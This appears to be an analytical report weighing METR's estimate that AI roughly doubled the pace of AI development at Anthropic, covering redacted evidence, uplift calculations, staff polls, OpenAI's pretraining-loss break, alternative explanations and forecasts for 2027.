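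METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on a doubling, but METR said it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Faster progress on tests may therefore mean a smaller gain in useful work.

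Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

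Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. But the hidden evidence can't have been decisive, because METR saw it and still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. People also have to review all this code, which has become a bottleneck.

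Kwa estimates that producing eight times as much code gives researchers an uplift of about 2.8, the square root of eight, if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The estimate hardly changes if extra code is a poor substitute for other work. In that case, researchers would have moved most of their time out of coding, and they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding itself had become more than 20 times as fast.

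AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a value near the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. Some of the code may also be worth little. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that AI made possible, which reduced one kind of error a thousandfold and would have taken a person an estimated four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on them. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

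Staff give much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

AI can also speed up people's work more than it increases the value of that work. Engineers and researchers in a separate survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold speed-up but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in value. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines a fourfold uplift more strictly than either measure. He takes it to mean that AI helps a company as much as if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking,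 four times as fast. When Anthropic published its figure, he considered an uplift that large very unlikely.

Anthropic has also measured its models' research ability with a fixed test, in which they speed up the training code for a small model. Claude's speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

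In another test, Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, in real sessions that had gone off course, and had a model propose the next step instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. But when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Such tests show that AI is getting better at parts of research, but not how much sooner Anthropic's next model will arrive as a result.

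### What Anthropic told the public about its pace

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace changed quickly during 2026. In April, it said AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

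This matters because a doubling counts as dramatic acceleration under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's share prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

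METR (2026) had also thought that the staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, provided little evidence about overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

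Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so better software must account for all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up could be smaller or have other causes. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and squaring the range to account for this gives an uplift of between 4 and 9.

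That would have been enough when progress first sped up. But faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that after several months AI might have to provide an uplift of about ten to keep up the pace, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day.

The table repeats the calculation for METR's different estimates, without the allowance for used-up discoveries. It uses the industry's usual growth rates, where larger training runs add two doublings of effective compute a year and better software adds 1.6. The last two columns show the uplift needed if AI caused only part of the extra speed.

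| Overall acceleration | Source of the estimate | AI caused all of it | AI caused 80% | AI caused 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative | 28 | 20 | 7.4 |

Each step magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so Cotra's tenfold uplift is much less certain than the doubling it is derived from. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, a threefold uplift is enough to explain AI's share. That is close to the uplift Kwa infers from Anthropic's code.

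Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift agrees well with the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's Slack polls. This is weak support, though, because the polls were about how fast people worked, and METR's survey suggests that speed rises more than the value of the work.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

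METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it might soon. So if METR's attribution is right, most of the acceleration comes from AI helping people rather than working alone.

Tadepalli objected on 28 November that growth in research compute reduces AI's share to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without training larger models. Suppose software progress became 2.5 times as fast, and labour and experiment compute matter equally. If AI alone were responsible, its uplift to labour would have to be about 6.3. But if experiment compute had also grown to 2.5 times its old trend, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough, and AI and compute would each account for half the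 increase.

One could reply that ordinary growth in compute can't explain the change, because compute was already growing fast before October 2025. Only growth faster than the earlier trend would reduce the share of the change credited to AI. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much compute it used for experiments in each quarter since early 2024.

Another explanation is that Anthropic adopted an existing training method late. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no similar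 change until late 2025, when it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning.

This explanation fits the timing of the change and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is hard to rule out with the index alone. OpenAI's faster pace lasted after 2024, so if Anthropic's lasts too, that would fit either explanation.

Model size could matter too. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using in early 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, some of the gain may have come from a one-time increase in compute, and progress could slow again as compute returns to its trend.

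METR's data make a single jump less likely. In data from public models alone, Mythos could look like one large step in an otherwise unchanged trend, but the newer internal models kept improving at the faster rate. dprkay finds that a mixture of the two also fits the data well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This fit leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, and dprkay expected such a pattern beforehand, so it's a useful alternative rather than a better estimate.

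### A sharper break at OpenAI

OpenAI's data show a much larger change in a narrower measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Researchers often report it as *perplexity* or the logarithm of perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI companies to adopt perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

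In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws instead predict that loss will fall more and more slowly.

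This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write working code after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

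Broader measures of OpenAI's progress haven't shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed in a note on 5 December. They suggest that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so one model could be much better than another at predicting text but have a smaller lead in solving problems when given time to reason. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research.

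The break may also have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model code-named Spud, which OpenAI finished around March 2026, was two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then apply that research to larger and larger training runs, using chips it already had. On this account, ordinary human work caused the break, and the trend before it was unusually slow. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation, but doesn't claim it's definitely right.

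Better training data could also contribute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs, but the results show that the source of an improvement can be easy to miss. OpenAI's test also uses only code, so training on more or better code could lower the loss on that test without improving the model as much in general.

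OpenAI expects AI to matter more in the next stage. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Loss figures can't show whether AI contributed to the advances of 2026. OpenAI would have to say who or what found each major improvement and how much each one lowered the loss.

### Discoveries outside the companies

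If AI were making research of every kind much faster, public data on discoveries might show it. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for such a speedup in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Records for training small models had not begun to fall noticeably faster, even though AI had contributed to them.

This is evidence against a large acceleration in public work on algorithms up to August. It's weaker evidence about AI companies, which have better internal models and far more compute. Records also improve irregularly, so a moderate change in pace could take a long time to show. The study came before the autumn's major results in mathematics, but faster progress in mathematics doesn't imply an equal speed-up in AI development, because mathematical proofs need no large training runs.

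Data on how AI companies use their own models also give reasons for caution. In Naam's comparison, the tasks that AI can handle at 80% reliability are more than 110 times as long in the original *AI 2027* scenario as they are inside either OpenAI or Google. AI that still struggles with long, messy assignments could speed up coding a great deal while leaving much of the research to people.

### How the estimates compare with forecasts

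METR's estimate is higher than some well-informed people expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That range is below METR's 95% confidence interval, but it overlaps with the results of METR's alternative analyses, and METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3.

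The forecast also looks more accurate if AI caused only part of the acceleration. If progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, well above Greenblatt's range. If AI caused only 40% of the increase, the figure is 1.36, just above the range. METR's estimate for all developers is 1.4, which gives a figure of 1.32 if AI caused 80% of the increase. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but how far off it was depends heavily on what caused the acceleration.

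Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings. He thinks AI is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Naam's comparison gives the opposite result because it measures how well AI does assigned work, while Mowshowitz looks at the pace of development. An AI company can be ahead of a forecast on one measure and behind it on the other.

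### A doubled pace and a pace that keeps rising

Anthropic's progress could be twice as fast as before without continuing to accelerate. METR's main comparison uses one rate before October 2025 and one after, so it doesn't show whether models improved faster in autumn 2026 than in spring. An earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR's analysis included more internal models, but the extra data may just have given a better estimate of the same rate.

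Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But even maintaining the current pace may require the uplift from AI to grow a lot each year. Suppose algorithmic efficiency tripled each year before AI helped, software progress is now 2.5 times as fast, and labour and experiment compute matter equally. If experiment compute keeps growing at its earlier rate, maintaining that pace requires uplift to grow about 27-fold a year if *r*, the returns to research effort, is 1, and nearly sixfold a year if *r* is 1.89, the highest central estimate for language models.

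The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff polls rose from fourfold in March to 12-fold in October, a rate of between six- and sevenfold a year. That would be roughly enough to keep the pace of AI progress steady if *r* is 1.89, but far too little if it is 1. The polls used different methods and probably overstate the value of AI's help, so they are a poor basis for a forecast. But they show why even a very large uplift today wouldn't guarantee further acceleration.

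Anthropic's index could distinguish the main possibilities within a year, if its tests remain hard enough to separate new models.

| Rise in AECI from October 2026 to October 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About 15 points | The faster pace was temporary |
| About 29 points | The faster pace lasted but didn't increase |
| About 55 points | The pace nearly doubled again |

These differences are large compared with the normal variation between versions of a model, since early and later versions of what appears to be the same model differ by less than two points on METR's chart. But scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which could make progress look slower than it is. Anthropic has also delayed its next training run, so a small slowdown in 2027 might result from that delay rather than from harder research problems.

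OpenAI's future losses should help test gw's explanation. If a backlog of human research caused the break, the rate of decline should return towards its old level once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare chips. If loss keeps falling at about 0.156 a year through 2027, a backlog is less likely to be the main cause. Even a steady decline would be a strong result, since scaling laws predict that each equal reduction in loss is harder to achieve than the last.

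Neither series can show that AI was the cause without data on the other inputs. The most useful addition would be quarterly figures for experiment compute, research staff and AI labour used in research. If compute and hiring stayed on their old trends while progress sped up again, AI would be the most likely explanation. The evidence would be stronger if several companies sped up again a few months after their staff got a better model for research. A late switch to reasoning models could not explain this second speed-up, because it can happen only once at each company.
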